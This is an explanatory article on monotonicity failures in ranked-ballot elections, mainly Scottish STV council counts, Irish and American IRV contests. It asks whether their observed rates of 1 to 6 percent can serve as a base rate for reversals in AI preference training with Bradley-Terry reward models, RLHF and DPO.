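# Monotonicity failures in real elections as a guide to how often preference-trained AI models reverse outcomes

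## What it means for added support to backfire

A method for combining many judgments into one result is monotonic if extra support for an option never makes that option's result worse. First-past-the-post voting is monotonic, because an extra vote never hurts the candidate who receives it. Several widely used ways of counting ranked ballots are not, so a candidate can lose an election because some voters moved that candidate up their ballots. Miller (2012), in *Closeness Matters*, credits a 1973 article by Smith with showing that voting rules with runoffs are open to such monotonicity failures. These failures seem to be uncommon in practice. McCune and Graham-Squire (2023), in *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections*, put each type of failure at about 1 to 4 percent of contests.

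Developers of AI language models also combine many judgments into one result. They ask people which of two responses is better, then train the model to produce more of what people prefer. This training can still lower a response's standing after someone has marked it as the better one. If gaining votes rarely hurts a candidate in real elections, winning a comparison may rarely hurt a response in preference training. Whether that inference holds depends on how each procedure works and on what exactly the election rates count.

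### How ranked ballots become winners

The single transferable vote (STV) fills several seats from one set of ranked ballots. Irish voters have elected the lower house of their parliament this way since 1921, and Scottish voters their local councils since 2007. Each voter ranks the candidates in order of preference and, in Scotland, may stop after one or two. Officials then work out the quota, the number of votes that secures a seat:

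quota = ⌊valid ballots ÷ (seats + 1)⌋ + 1

The brackets mean that any fraction is dropped. The worked example in the Electoral Management Board for Scotland's *Scottish Local Government Elections Single Transferable Vote (STV) Factsheet* has three seats and 2,888 valid ballots. Dividing 2,888 by four gives 722, and adding one gives a quota of 723.

In that example, one candidate has 998 first preferences, 275 more than needed to win a seat. To transfer this surplus, officials pass each of the 998 ballots to the next candidate it names, if any, at a reduced value of 275 ÷ 998, or 0.27555 of a vote. If 400 of those ballots named the same candidate next, that candidate would gain about 110 votes.

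When no candidate has reached the quota, the one with the fewest votes is eliminated. Each of that candidate's ballots passes, at its current value, to the next preference still in the contest. Surplus transfers and eliminations continue until the seats are full or there are only as many candidates left as seats, so the last winner may fall short of the quota.

Instant runoff voting (IRV) is STV with one seat. The quota is a bare majority, and the count ends once a candidate reaches it, so there is never a surplus to transfer and votes move only when a candidate is eliminated. Minneapolis, Oakland and San Francisco use IRV for local elections.

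### Three ways a count can fail

An election has an upward failure if a winner would lose if some voters ranked that candidate higher. It has a downward failure if a loser would win if some voters ranked that candidate lower. In both cases, the other candidates stay in the same order relative to one another on the changed ballots. A no-show failure occurs if some voters would get a result they prefer by not voting.

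One small invented election has all three. In it, 29 voters use IRV to choose among candidates A, B and C. Twelve rank B first, C second and A third. Nine rank A first, B second and C third. The other eight rank C first, A second and B third.

| Ballots | First preferences (A, B, C) | Drops out first | Final round | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As cast | 9, 12, 8 | C | A 17, B 12 | A |
| Five of B's voters move A from last to first | 14, 7, 8 | B | C 15, A 14 | C |
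| Two of B's voters put C above B | 9, 10, 10 | A | B 19, C 10 | B |
| Five of B's voters stay at home | 9, 7, 8 | B | C 15, A 9 | C |

On the ballots as cast, C drops out, C's supporters prefer A to B, and A wins easily. Suppose instead that five of B's voters change their minds and put A first. A rises to 14 first preferences, one short of a majority. But B falls to seven and drops out in place of C, and B's remaining voters prefer C to A. A then loses to C by one vote, despite having five more first preferences than before. The added support hurt A because it came from B's voters, which eliminated the rival A could beat and left A facing C.

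In the other two rows, the winner also changes because a different candidate drops out. B loses on the original ballots but wins if two supporters demote B to second place, because A then drops out and A's voters prefer B to C. If five of B's voters stay at home, C wins instead of A. Those five ranked C second and A last, so by voting they caused the result they liked least.

### From comparisons to scores

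A language model first learns from a very large amount of text and then, usually, from examples of good responses that people have written. Developers next train it on comparisons, which are judgments that one response, *a*, is better than another, *b*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public data set in which somebody asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and the preferred answer, from another model, was Cyril Ramaphosa, with advice to check a recent source. Developers collect comparisons partly because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

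Verdicts conflict, so they need a model that tolerates noise. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every response a score. If *d* is the score of *a* minus the score of *b*, the chance that a person prefers *a* is

P(*a* beats *b*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*d*))

This is the logistic function of the gap. Equal scores give a chance of 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives about 73 percent and a gap of 2 about 88 percent. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by assuming that a person perceives the true score of each response plus some random error, and picks whichever looks higher. If the errors are independent and follow a bell-like distribution called the standard Gumbel, the result is exactly the logistic formula.

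Fitting estimates the scores from the verdicts. For each comparison, the developer computes a loss, −log P, which is small when the model assigned the actual verdict a high probability and large otherwise. If the verdict is for *a*, the loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when *a* already leads by 2, and 2.13 when *a* trails by 2. The computer then searches for the scores that minimize the total loss, often with a penalty for extreme values. As Liu and colleagues point out, only differences between scores affect the fit. Adding 10 to every score would not change any predicted verdict.

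In the simplest version, each item has its own score. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) proves that this version is monotone. But it can't usefully score an item that nobody has compared, and a language model can produce unlimited responses. Developers therefore fit a reward model, usually a language model whose final layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number. The reward model converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers (4,096 in LLaMA 7B, a widely used model), and computes the score as a weighted sum of that list. A comparison between two responses shifts the weights, which are also used to score every other response.

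Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the scores to train the language model. The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the language model's earlier behavior. Zeng and colleagues give the ideal solution, which multiplies the earlier model's probability for each response by e^(score ÷ β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The odds between two responses therefore depend on the gap between their scores, but the probability of any single response also depends on the scores of all the others.

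Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, using the same Bradley–Terry loss. It replaces the reward model's score with a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the model being trained and its probability under a fixed reference model.

Backfiring is harder to define for a preference-trained model than for an election, which has winners and losers. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several meanings. Pairwise monotonicity requires that adding the comparison "*a* is better than *b*" never reduce *a*'s score relative to *b*'s. Individual-score monotonicity requires that *a*'s score never fall and *b*'s never rise. A model can satisfy the first condition and violate the second. For example, if adding the comparison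 lowers *a* from 1.0 to 0.8 and *b* from 0.5 to 0.1, the gap widens from 0.5 to 0.7 even though the preferred response's own score falls.

### Changing an input and adding one

Support can grow in two ways, and a method may handle one well and the other badly. Felsenthal and Nurmi define both for elections in *Monotonicity violations by Borda's elimination and Nanson's rules*. In a fixed electorate, the same people vote, and a candidate gains support when a voter who preferred somebody else switches or becomes indifferent. In a variable electorate, a candidate gains support when new voters arrive who rank that candidate first. Upward and downward failures occur in fixed electorates, while no-show failures occur in variable ones.

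Preference learning has the same division. Fageot and colleagues distinguish an update, which alters a comparison already in the data, from an append, which adds a new one. When the data record only which option is better, an update can only reverse that verdict. Some systems also record how strongly a person prefers one option to the other, so an update can strengthen a preference without reversing it.

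When verdicts are graded, adding a new report and strengthening an old one can have opposite effects. Suppose *a* already leads *b* by 2, and a new judge reports a mild preference for *a*, worth 0.5. In a version of the model that penalizes the squared distance between the gap and the report, the new report pulls the gap down toward 0.5, even though the judge preferred *a*. Strengthening an old report from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the gap, wherever it stood before. Fageot and colleagues therefore count an added comparison as support only if it expresses the strongest preference on the scale. An ordinary better-or-worse verdict always meets that condition.

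A developer who gathers more comparisons is adding inputs, so no-show failures are a closer match than upward failures, the kind most often discussed in elections. But a ballot is still a larger input than a single comparison, since ranking three candidates makes three comparisons at once.

### Possible failures and actual ones

McCune and Graham-Squire count an upward failure when moving the winning candidate up on some of the ballots would make that candidate lose, even if nobody actually changed a ballot. Miller calls such elections "vulnerable to monotonicity failure" and remarks that the failure is mostly hidden from view because it depends on a comparison with ballots that nobody cast.

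An actual failure requires votes to change and the result to reverse because of it, which seldom happens in elections because people vote once. Miller imagines a case modeled on the 2009 race for mayor of Burlington, Vermont. Officials announce first-preference shares of 45 percent for the Progressive, 28 for the Republican and 27 for the Democrat, and the Progressive wins the runoff. A recount then moves 2 percent of the vote, credited to the Republican by mistake, to the Progressive. The Republican is now eliminated instead of the Democrat, the Republican's voters turn to the Democrat, and the Progressive loses because of the extra votes.

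An upward failure can be possible in an election even if only a very specific shift in votes would produce it. In the invented election of 29 voters, A loses if exactly five of B's supporters move A to the top of their ballots. If three do, C still drops out first and A still wins. If four do, B and C tie for last place. If six do, A has an outright majority. Any number of C's supporters could move A to the top without making A lose. A survey of elections would still count this contest as an upward failure, with the same weight as one in which almost any gain would have made the winner lose.

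Counting possible failures seems a reasonable way to test a voting rule, but it does not help much with predicting how often anyone will suffer a reversal. McCune (2024), in *Single Transferable Vote and Paradoxes of Negative and Positive Involvement*, discusses a failure that depends on 26 extra voters who may not exist. He defends considering such cases because one way to judge a voting method is to see whether it behaves reasonably when the ballots change. Felsenthal and Nurmi go further and would perhaps reject every procedure open to monotonicity failures. But McCune and Graham-Squire call the failures "offensive only in hindsight" and warn against reading their no-show rate, 3.6 percent of elections, as the share of voters who would have done better by staying at home. The sets of ballots that produce a failure are small and have to be chosen precisely.

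Published election rates are the shares of elections in which some set of changes would backfire. Someone who trains a model on a comparison and checks the score before and after sees the effect of only one actual change. The equivalent of the election rate would be the share of models for which at least one possible comparison would backfire. Because the possible comparisons are practically endless, that share could be close to 100 percent even if the comparisons people actually make rarely backfire.

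### Elections as a base rate

A base rate is the frequency of an event in a class of past cases, used as a first estimate for a new case. If 2 percent of a hospital's patients have had complications after an operation, 2 percent is a sensible first estimate for the next patient, unless that patient is thirty years older than any of the others. The estimate is more trustworthy the more closely the new case resembles the past cases in ways that affect the event.

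Even within elections, the rate of monotonicity failure depends greatly on which contests are counted. Miller took results from 2,642 English parliamentary contests, estimated second preferences from surveys, and found that around 1 to 2 percent would have been vulnerable to such failures under IRV. Among the closest three-way contests, the share was near or above half.

Learned models are further removed from elections. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares the two settings. In the standard theory of voting, a fixed group of voters ranks a fixed list of candidates to choose one winner or a few. In preference learning, each evaluator sees a different small sample from an unlimited supply of responses, and the aim is to score any response, including those nobody has judged. Elections have no equivalent of scoring unjudged responses, because votes are counted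 only for candidates who stood.

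## Scottish council elections: 1,079 counts searched for failures

The largest search for monotonicity failures in real ballots comes from Scotland. McCune and Graham-Squire collected the ballots from 1,079 local elections between 2012 and 2022 and wrote programs to search each election for a change that would have backfired. They found such a change in 62 of them.

### The elections and the ballots

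Scotland has 32 councils, and every five years the voters in each ward choose several councilors by STV. Of the 1,079 elections, 1,049 filled more than one seat, almost always three or four. The other 30 filled a single seat by IRV, usually because a councilor had died or resigned. Most elections had six to eight candidates. The elections were small, with between 661 and 14,207 valid ballots each and a median of 4,790.

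For every election, the researchers knew how many voters had cast each ranking, so they could change some ballots, rerun the count and see who won. In most earlier studies, researchers had only the candidates' totals or opinion polls, and had to guess where votes would have gone.

Scottish voters don't rank many candidates. The average ballot ranks 2.98 candidates in three-seat contests and 3.30 in four-seat ones. Having more candidates to choose from makes little difference, and with ten candidates and four seats the average is only 3.73. McCune and Graham-Squire assumed that voters prefer every candidate they rank to any they leave off, and assumed nothing about how voters would order the rest.

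Short ballots complicate the definitions. If a winner was missing from a ballot, the researchers could still move that winner to the top, because this leaves the other candidates in the same order. But they could not move a candidate down a ballot that named no one else, so they let the voter switch to a different first preference and called any resulting downward failure "weak". They were stricter about no-show failures, reporting one only if the voters who stayed at home had not ranked the unwanted winner among their top three (or four, in a four-seat contest).

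### How the search worked

When three candidates compete for one seat, known conditions determine whether a monotonicity failure is possible. None of the 1,079 elections was that small, and no such conditions are known for larger ones. A program therefore has to find a set of ballots that produces a failure, and there are too many sets to try them all.

McCune and Graham-Squire's first program starts from the round-by-round totals. To look for an upward failure, it takes each pairing of a winner with another candidate and goes through each elimination. It checks whether the winner could take enough first preferences from the other candidate to have that candidate eliminated before the one who actually was, without the winner reaching the quota too soon. If so, it moves the winner to the top of those ballots and reruns the count. The program then tries changing the order in which candidates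 win seats, by moving votes from an early winner to a later one so that the early winner reaches the quota in a later round.

The second program uses brute force. It moves a winner up on one ballot after another, starting with the ballots that already rank that winner second, and checks whether the winner then loses. It found no upward or downward failures that the first program had missed, but it did find several more no-show failures.

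The researchers confirmed by hand every failure they found. They also read through the totals for all 1,079 elections, looking for suspicious rounds, and found no further cases. They believe they have all or almost all of the failures but can't be certain, so their rates are lower bounds. Such searches are hard. Even deciding whether changing a single ballot could alter an STV result is NP-hard (Heitzmann 2026, *STV Audit Graphs*), which means no known method is guaranteed to answer quickly for large elections.

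A 2012 contest in Argyll and Bute shows how easily a search could miss a monotonicity failure. MacDonald, an independent, survived the last elimination by 0.7 of a vote. In *Anomalies and Manipulation in Scottish Single Transferable Vote Elections*, Graham-Squire and McCune (2024) calculated that MacDonald would have lost the seat if voters whose ballots were worth between 5.03 and 5.5 votes in total had moved MacDonald above Glen-Lee, another winner. Because five full votes were too few and six too many, they made up the fraction with two ballots that counted for only about a tenth of a vote each, having already helped to elect a third candidate.

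The exception is seat-number failures, in which a candidate would win with fewer seats but loses with more. The researchers could not miss any of these because they only had to rerun each count with fewer seats.

### What the search found

The intervals in the table use Wilson's method, a standard way to put a margin of error on a proportion.

| Type of failure | Elections | Rate | 95% interval |
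|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 23 of 1,079 | 2.1% | 1.4% to 3.2% |
| Downward | 17 of 1,049 | 1.6% | 1.0% to 2.6% |
| No-show | 39 of 1,079 | 3.6% | 2.7% to 4.9% |
| Seat-number | 9 of 1,049 | 0.86% | 0.5% to 1.6% |
| Any of these | 62 of 1,079 | 5.7% | 4.5% to 7.3% |

The rates for downward and seat-number failures exclude one-seat contests, because seat-number failures can't occur in them and the search found no downward failures there. The only one-seat contest with a failure of any kind was a 2017 by-election in Perth City South.

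The intervals cover chance variation but not failures that the search missed. They also treat the elections as independent, which isn't quite right because the same wards vote every five years, and five of them appear twice among the 62 elections with a failure. When Graham-Squire and McCune later extended the data back to 2007, they added 21 multi-seat contests and found no more failures.

Nineteen of the 23 elections with an upward failure also have a no-show failure, which makes sense if the same narrow margin causes both. But 18 elections have only a no-show failure, and the nine with a seat-number failure have no other type of failure. The totals don't include involvement paradoxes, a related problem involving added ballots that McCune examined separately.

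The number of ballots that must change to produce a failure varies widely. In the Almond and Earn ward in 2012, a winner called Jack would have lost if one particular voter had ranked Jack first instead of second. In Glasgow's Calton ward in 2017, a failure required moving the winner up on 490 ballots. Changing 20 or fewer ballots was enough in at least 12 of the 23 elections with an upward failure. But those ballots usually had to come from one particular rival's supporters, as in the invented election of 29 voters.

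### How ten voters defeated their second choice

In 2022, seven candidates stood for four seats in Ward 7 of West Lothian. The quota was 1,228. J. Dickson of the Scottish National Party (SNP) passed it easily on first preferences, and Paul of Labour passed it by nine votes. After the surplus transfers and two eliminations, three candidates remained for the last two seats: M. Dickson (SNP), Sullivan (Labour) and Fairbairn (Conservative). Fairbairn was less than two votes behind Sullivan and was eliminated.

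Some voters ranked Paul first, Fairbairn second and nobody else. If ten of them had stayed at home, both candidates would have won.

| | As cast | Ten ballots removed |
|---|---|---|
| Quota | 1,228 | 1,226 |
| Paul's first preferences | 1,237 | 1,227 |
| Paul's surplus | 9 | 1 |
| Sullivan's share of that surplus | 7.08 | 0.79 |
| Fairbairn's share of that surplus | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Sullivan before the last elimination | 1,189.20 | 1,182.76 |
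| Fairbairn before the last elimination | 1,187.34 | 1,186.86 |
| Last to drop out | Fairbairn | Sullivan |

Removing ten ballots cuts Paul's total by ten but the quota by only two, so Paul's surplus shrinks by eight. Most of Paul's supporters had ranked Sullivan, the other Labour candidate, next, so Sullivan received 79 percent of the surplus and Fairbairn about 5 percent. The ten voters therefore added eight votes to a surplus that went mainly to Sullivan, the rival their second choice had to beat.

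One-seat contests can't fail in this way because they have no surplus to transfer. In those contests, a no-show failure always involves a change in the order in which candidates drop out. In West Lothian, by contrast, candidates win and drop out in the same order with or without the ten ballots, up to the final elimination.

The quota also matters in a downward failure in the Ellon and District ward in 2017. Davidson was 17 votes short of the quota at the start, while Owen had more than twice the quota and a surplus of 1,154. Over half of that surplus went to Davidson. If 17 of Morgan's supporters had ranked Davidson first and Morgan second, instead of the other way around, Davidson would have won a seat at once and been ineligible for Owen's votes. More of those votes would then have gone to Morgan, who would have had 851 votes after the transfer instead of 548 and would have won a seat.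 Morgan was the only loser among five candidates for four seats, so a failure in a multi-seat contest can occur without many strong rivals.

Such mechanisms seem to explain why no-show failures are more common than the other types in Scotland. The same two researchers had found no-show failures in only 0.5 percent of American one-seat elections that went past the first round. No-show failures are also the closest match to adding a comparison in preference learning, but part of the 3.6 percent comes from quotas and surpluses, which preference learning doesn't have.

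### Failures cluster in close contests

McCune and Graham-Squire tried several definitions of a close election. The main one uses the vote totals of three candidates who are still in the contest in the same round, at least one of whom goes on to win and at least one to lose. The election is close if the smallest total is at least a chosen percentage of the largest.

| Multi-seat elections | Number | With a failure | Rate |
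|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,049 | 61 | 5.8% |
| Three candidates, smallest at least 50% of largest | 865 | 61 | 7.1% |
| Three candidates, smallest at least 95% of largest | 43 | 13 | 30.2% |
| A future winner and loser, smaller at least 95% of larger | 346 | 56 | 16.2% |

At the loose threshold of 50 percent, the test excludes 184 elections, none of which had a failure. At the 95 percent threshold, only 43 elections remain, and nearly a third of them had a failure. That rate is uncertain because the group is small, and its 95 percent interval is about 19 to 45 percent.

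Three-way near-ties still account for only 13 of the 61 elections with failures. A narrow gap between two candidates is a better predictor of failure. In 56 of the 61, a future winner and a future loser were within 5 percent of each other in some round. Of the 703 elections without such a pair, five had a failure, or 0.7 percent. The overall rate of 5.8 percent therefore averages two quite different groups, and is a poor estimate for a contest whose closeness is known.

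### Why the rates are lower than theory predicts

Theoretical models give failure rates of 12.5 to 51 percent for close one-seat contests. McCune and Graham-Squire found no rate near the top of that range, and they offer two reasons.

The first explanation is that real electorates are less divided than those in the models. Many models draw ballots at random, which often produces majorities that prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In all but 18 of the 1,049 multi-seat elections, the seats could have been filled with candidates who would each beat every remaining candidate head to head. Four of those 18 elections (22 percent) had a monotonicity failure, which fits the explanation, though 18 elections are too few to show much.

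The second reason is that theoretical work generally assumes complete ballots. McCune and Naber (2026), in *Ballot Exhaustion in Multiwinner Single Transferable Vote Elections*, found that 58.0 percent of Scottish ballots rank fewer candidates than there are seats, and only 13.2 percent are complete. Upward failures depend on transfers, and short ballots often can't transfer. In the invented election of 29 voters, A loses after gaining five of B's supporters because the ballots of B's other seven supporters transfer to C. If those seven had listed only B, their ballots would not have transferred, and A would have beaten C by 14 votes to 8.

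But short ballots can also create a failure. Suppose that of 30 voters, ten rank A first, nine rank C first and A second, five rank B first and C second, and six rank B first and A second. C is eliminated and A wins. If three of the last six voters move A to the top, B is eliminated instead, and A still beats C by 16 to 14. If those six had originally listed only B, the same three switches would make A lose to C by 14 to 13, because the other three ballots would not transfer to A.

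It is therefore unclear how much of the gap short ballots explain. McCune and Graham-Squire expect short ballots to reduce the number of failures but say the precise effect is unknown. Their argument is strongest for downward failures, since a short ballot leaves less room to move a candidate down. They also acknowledge that better search code might find more failures and close some of the gap.

Filling in the missing preferences would be one way to find out. McCune and Naber did this for a different purpose in 1,070 elections, extending each short ballot based on longer ballots that begin the same way. The winners changed in 130 elections, or 12 percent, so the preferences voters leave out do affect results. They did not search the completed ballots for monotonicity failures, a step Graham-Squire and McCune list as future work.

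Short ballots can also include more than one party. The Electoral Reform Society's *The Power of Preferences STV in Scottish Local Elections* (2022) reports that around seven in ten Conservative, Labour and SNP supporters ranked other parties or independents after their own party's candidates. Votes can therefore still transfer between rivals, and upward failures usually depend on such transfers.

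### Earlier claims that failures almost never happen

In the 1990s, an inquiry for Britain's Labour Party rejected STV for the House of Commons partly because it can violate monotonicity. Allard, a statistician on the council of the Electoral Reform Society, replied in *Estimating the Probability of Monotonicity Failure in a UK General Election* (1996) that in political terms the risk "may as well be zero." He considered three candidates from different parties competing for the last seat in a constituency, treated every split of the vote among them as equally likely, and took the transfers from an exit poll of 3,983 London voters. He put the chance of a failure at 0.00025 per constituency, or about one case every 115 years across the country.

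Allard modeled downward failures in which a party loses a seat. McCune and Graham-Squire found that downward failures harmed a party in 15 of 1,049 Scottish elections, or 1.4 percent, which is more than 50 times his estimate. Part of the difference is that he considered only the last three candidates, because he thought earlier rounds would hardly ever matter. An earlier round did matter in Stonehaven and Lower Deeside in 2012, where Samways was eliminated in the second of nine rounds but would have won a seat if some voters had ranked one of the actual winners higher.

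Patrick Bradley, a former chief electoral officer for Northern Ireland, wrote in 1995 that 22 years of STV elections there had produced no evidence of monotonicity failures. Miller notes that a standard textbook cited both Allard and Bradley to support the claim that nothing showed such failures to be common. FairVote, an American group that campaigns for IRV, went further and said there was no evidence that a monotonicity failure had ever played a role in an IRV election.

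Bradley unsurprisingly saw no monotonicity failures, since, as Gallagher (2013) points out in *Monotonicity and non-monotonicity at PR-STV elections*, a failure doesn't leap out of a result "waving a flag and shouting for attention". Gallagher searched 1,326 contests in the Republic of Ireland and Northern Ireland between 1922 and 2011 for a pattern in which a front-runner has a comfortable lead over two closely matched rivals. The weaker rival drops out, and that rival's voters lift the other one past the front-runner. If the front-runner had lost a few votes to the weaker rival, the stronger one would have dropped out instead and the front-runner would have won.

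He found 20 likely cases, or 1.5 percent. One is from Armagh, Northern Ireland, in 1982, during the years that Bradley described. O'Hanlon had 4,801 votes, News 3,781 and French 3,495. French was eliminated, and the transfers put News ahead of O'Hanlon. If 287 of O'Hanlon's votes had gone to French, News would have been eliminated instead. O'Hanlon and News belonged to the same party, so News's votes would have gone mostly to O'Hanlon, who would have won the seat.

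Gallagher had no ballots because the Irish authorities don't keep them. He judged each case from how supporters of the same parties had transferred their votes elsewhere, so some of his 20 cases may be wrong. His method would also miss failures like the one in West Lothian, which don't fit the pattern. Still, his cases are downward failures, and his rate of 1.5 percent is very close to the 1.6 percent that McCune and Graham-Squire found with complete ballots. Two such different methods would be unlikely to agree by chance if the true rate were near Allard's.

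### A case against STV, or a tolerable cost

McCune and Graham-Squire expect each type of failure to occur in about 3 to 13 of the roughly 350 contests in a Scottish election year. They call this "small but not minuscule" and leave the verdict to the reader. Anyone who thinks gaining support should never hurt a candidate can treat their results as a strong argument against STV, while someone who values its benefits, such as proportional representation, may reasonably accept the risk.

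Gallagher sees the same choice in how to interpret the Irish figures. The political scientist William Riker considered a lack of monotonicity the worst flaw an electoral system could have, and on that view 20 cases are highly disturbing. If monotonicity is merely desirable, it is reassuring that 98.5 percent of contests had no failure.

Others defend STV by arguing that nobody could predict the failures well enough to exploit them. The Scottish evidence supports this. A party would need extremely accurate polls, and would then have to persuade a few specific voters to change their ballots in a particular way. Some add that since voters can't see the distortion, they may regard it as random. Gallagher is not convinced by this last argument. He says people would hardly accept it as a feature of the system if a counting machine randomly altered some of the votes.

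## One-seat runoffs: why three close candidates are needed

A one-seat count can fail monotonicity only if the elimination order changes, so we can work out exactly when a three-candidate contest is at risk. The 2017 Perth City South by-election, the only Scottish case, is an example.

### A by-election in Perth

Six candidates ran, and the weakest three were eliminated first. McCune and Graham-Squire give the ballots after those eliminations, sorted here by the next remaining choice.

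| First choice | Ballots | Next is Barrett | Next is Coates | Next is Leitch | No next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett | 1,733 | – | 619 | 344 | 770 |
| Coates | 1,762 | 867 | – | 49 | 846 |
| Leitch | 1,883 | 620 | 96 | – | 1,167 |

Barrett was 29 votes behind Coates and dropped out. Coates then beat Leitch by 2,381 votes to 2,227.

Suppose 151 of the voters who listed only Leitch had put Coates first and Leitch second. Coates would have risen to 1,913 votes, but Leitch would have fallen to 1,732, one fewer than Barrett, and been eliminated in Barrett's place. Most of Leitch's transferable ballots name Barrett next, so Barrett would have beaten Coates by 2,353 to 2,009.

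The same contest has a no-show failure, meaning that some voters got a worse result by voting than they would have by staying at home. If 151 voters who ranked Leitch first, Barrett second and Coates third had not voted, Leitch would again have dropped out with 1,732 votes, and Barrett would have beaten Coates, the actual winner, by 2,202 to 1,858.

The upward failure occurs only if between 150 and 495 Leitch-only voters switch to Coates. At 150, Leitch and Barrett tie for last place. At 495, Coates ties with Barrett in the final, and beyond that Coates wins again. On the ballots as cast, Barrett would have beaten Coates head to head by 2,353 to 1,858 and Leitch by 2,600 to 1,932, but had too few first preferences to reach the final.

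### When an upward failure is possible

X wins a runoff against Y after Z is eliminated in third place. Taking first preferences from Z can't hurt X, because Z is still eliminated and X still beats Y. Extra first preferences can hurt X only if they come from Y and leave Y behind Z.

X must also stay below half of the first preferences, because a candidate with a majority wins immediately. Y and Z then share more than half, and Z, now larger than Y, must have more than a quarter. Z's first preferences have not changed, so Z also started with more than a quarter. X and Y both started ahead of Z, so all three candidates started with more than a quarter.

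The algebra gives the same result. With *n* ballots and *x*, *y* and *z* first preferences, the number of votes that move must be more than *y* − *z* and less than *n*/2 − *x*. There is room for such a number only if

*y* − *z* < *n*/2 − *x*

and because *x* = *n* − *y* − *z*, this simplifies to *z* > *n*/4.

Z must then beat X in the new final. Raising X on some ballots can't help Z against X, so more voters must have preferred Z to X than X to Z from the start. Miller proves that these two conditions are both necessary and sufficient if everyone ranks all three candidates. X can first win over the Y voters who already prefer X to Z, which leaves the margin between X and Z unchanged. If there are too few of them to put Y behind Z, all of Y's remaining voters prefer Z to X. Once X has won over just enough of those voters to put Y last, Y still has almost as many votes as Z. Z's total therefore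 nearly doubles in the final, which gives Z more than half the votes because Z started with more than a quarter.

Miller's conditions restate, in simpler terms, ones that Lepelley, Chantreuil and Berg published in 1996. Morton (2025), in *The Australian Vote*, builds on the same work and reaches the same threshold, a quarter of the ballots. Perth City South meets both conditions, because Barrett had 1,733 votes, more than a quarter of the 5,378 ballots (1,344.5), and would have beaten Coates. The threshold still applies when voters leave candidates off their ballots, because it depends only on first preferences. But the second condition then no longer guarantees a failure, because some of Y's ballots may not transfer to anyone.

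A close three-way race is therefore not enough to produce a monotonicity failure. *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (McCune and Wilson, 2025) gives the ballots from a 2022 Alaska Senate race in which Giessel had 5,653 first preferences, Holland 5,535 and Cacy 5,521. Cacy was eliminated and Giessel won. No added support could have made Giessel lose, because Giessel would also have beaten Cacy, by 8,258 to 5,762.

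The winner is much more vulnerable to an upward failure when a compromise candidate comes third. Miller considers elections in which one candidate stands between the other two and nobody ranks that candidate last. In these elections, an upward failure is possible whenever all three have more than a quarter of the first preferences and the compromise candidate comes third. Among his simulated elections that met the threshold, 80.5 percent were vulnerable to failure when the compromise candidate was generally the weakest of the three, compared with 9.5 percent when one of the others was.

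Downward failures have a different threshold. The winner must start with less than a third of the vote, because the beaten finalist has to lose first preferences to the third-placed candidate until the winner comes last, and whoever comes last of three has less than a third. Coates met this condition in Perth City South, with 32.8 percent. If 30 of Leitch's supporters had put Barrett first, Coates would have dropped out. But Leitch would then have lost to Barrett by 2,630 to 1,902, so the election has no downward failure.

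### How often American elections fail

The published American rates range from under 1 percent to nearly 8 percent, depending on which elections the researchers count. Graham-Squire and Zayatz examined IRV elections in San Francisco and Alameda County, California, from 2008 to 2016, together with the 2009 race for mayor of Burlington, Vermont. McCune and Graham-Squire report their single upward failure in three ways:

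| Elections counted | Upward failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All IRV elections | 1 of 135 | 0.74% |
| Those that went past the first round | 1 of 37 | 2.7% |
| Competitive contests among three candidates | 1 of 13 | 7.7% |

The only monotonicity failure was in Burlington, so the California elections had none. Earlier researchers had already documented the Burlington failure. One failure in 13 cases is compatible with a true rate between about 1 and 33 percent.

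Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, cover a larger sample, 182 elections in which nobody had a first-round majority. They report three upward failures (1.6 percent), two downward failures (1.1 percent) and one no-show failure (0.5 percent). McCune and Graham-Squire later quote 2.2 percent upward and 1.6 percent downward. One more election with both failures would account for the difference, and they list such a case, a 2022 school board race in Oakland. They say the sample excludes easily 100 or more elections that had a first-round majority. Including those would reduce the upward failure rate to around 1 percent.

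The best-known case is Alaska's special election for the US House of Representatives in August 2022. Peltola, a Democrat, had 75,799 first preferences, against 58,974 for Palin and 53,810 for Begich, both Republicans. Begich was eliminated, and Peltola beat Palin by 91,277 to 86,044. If 6,000 voters who listed only Palin had put Peltola first, Palin would have been eliminated instead. Most of Palin's transferable ballots named Begich next, and he would have beaten Peltola by about 2,400 votes. Begich would also have won if 5,400 voters who ranked Palin first and him second had stayed at home, which would have given those voters their second choice instead of Peltola.

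Some of the other cases depend on a much narrower range of vote changes. In a 2020 race for San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, Engardio lost to Melgar in the final round after Nguyen was eliminated. Graham-Squire and McCune show that Engardio would have won if 800 of his supporters had ranked Nguyen first. Based on the ballots they print, the number has to be between 798 and 802, because Melgar would not be eliminated if fewer switched, and Engardio would not beat Nguyen if more did.

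A 2021 Minneapolis election had both an upward and a downward failure. Miller had shown that a three-candidate contest can have both only if it contains a cycle, in which each candidate would beat one rival head to head and lose to the other. The Minneapolis election had such a cycle, and it was the only one of the 182 contests in which no candidate would have beaten every rival head to head.

### French presidential elections

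McCune and Graham-Squire cite a much higher rate for France, where 20 percent of presidential elections (two of ten) probably had a failure. The figure comes from *Monotonicity violations under plurality with a runoff* (Keskin, Sanver and Tosunlu, 2022). With so few elections, the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 6 to 51 percent.

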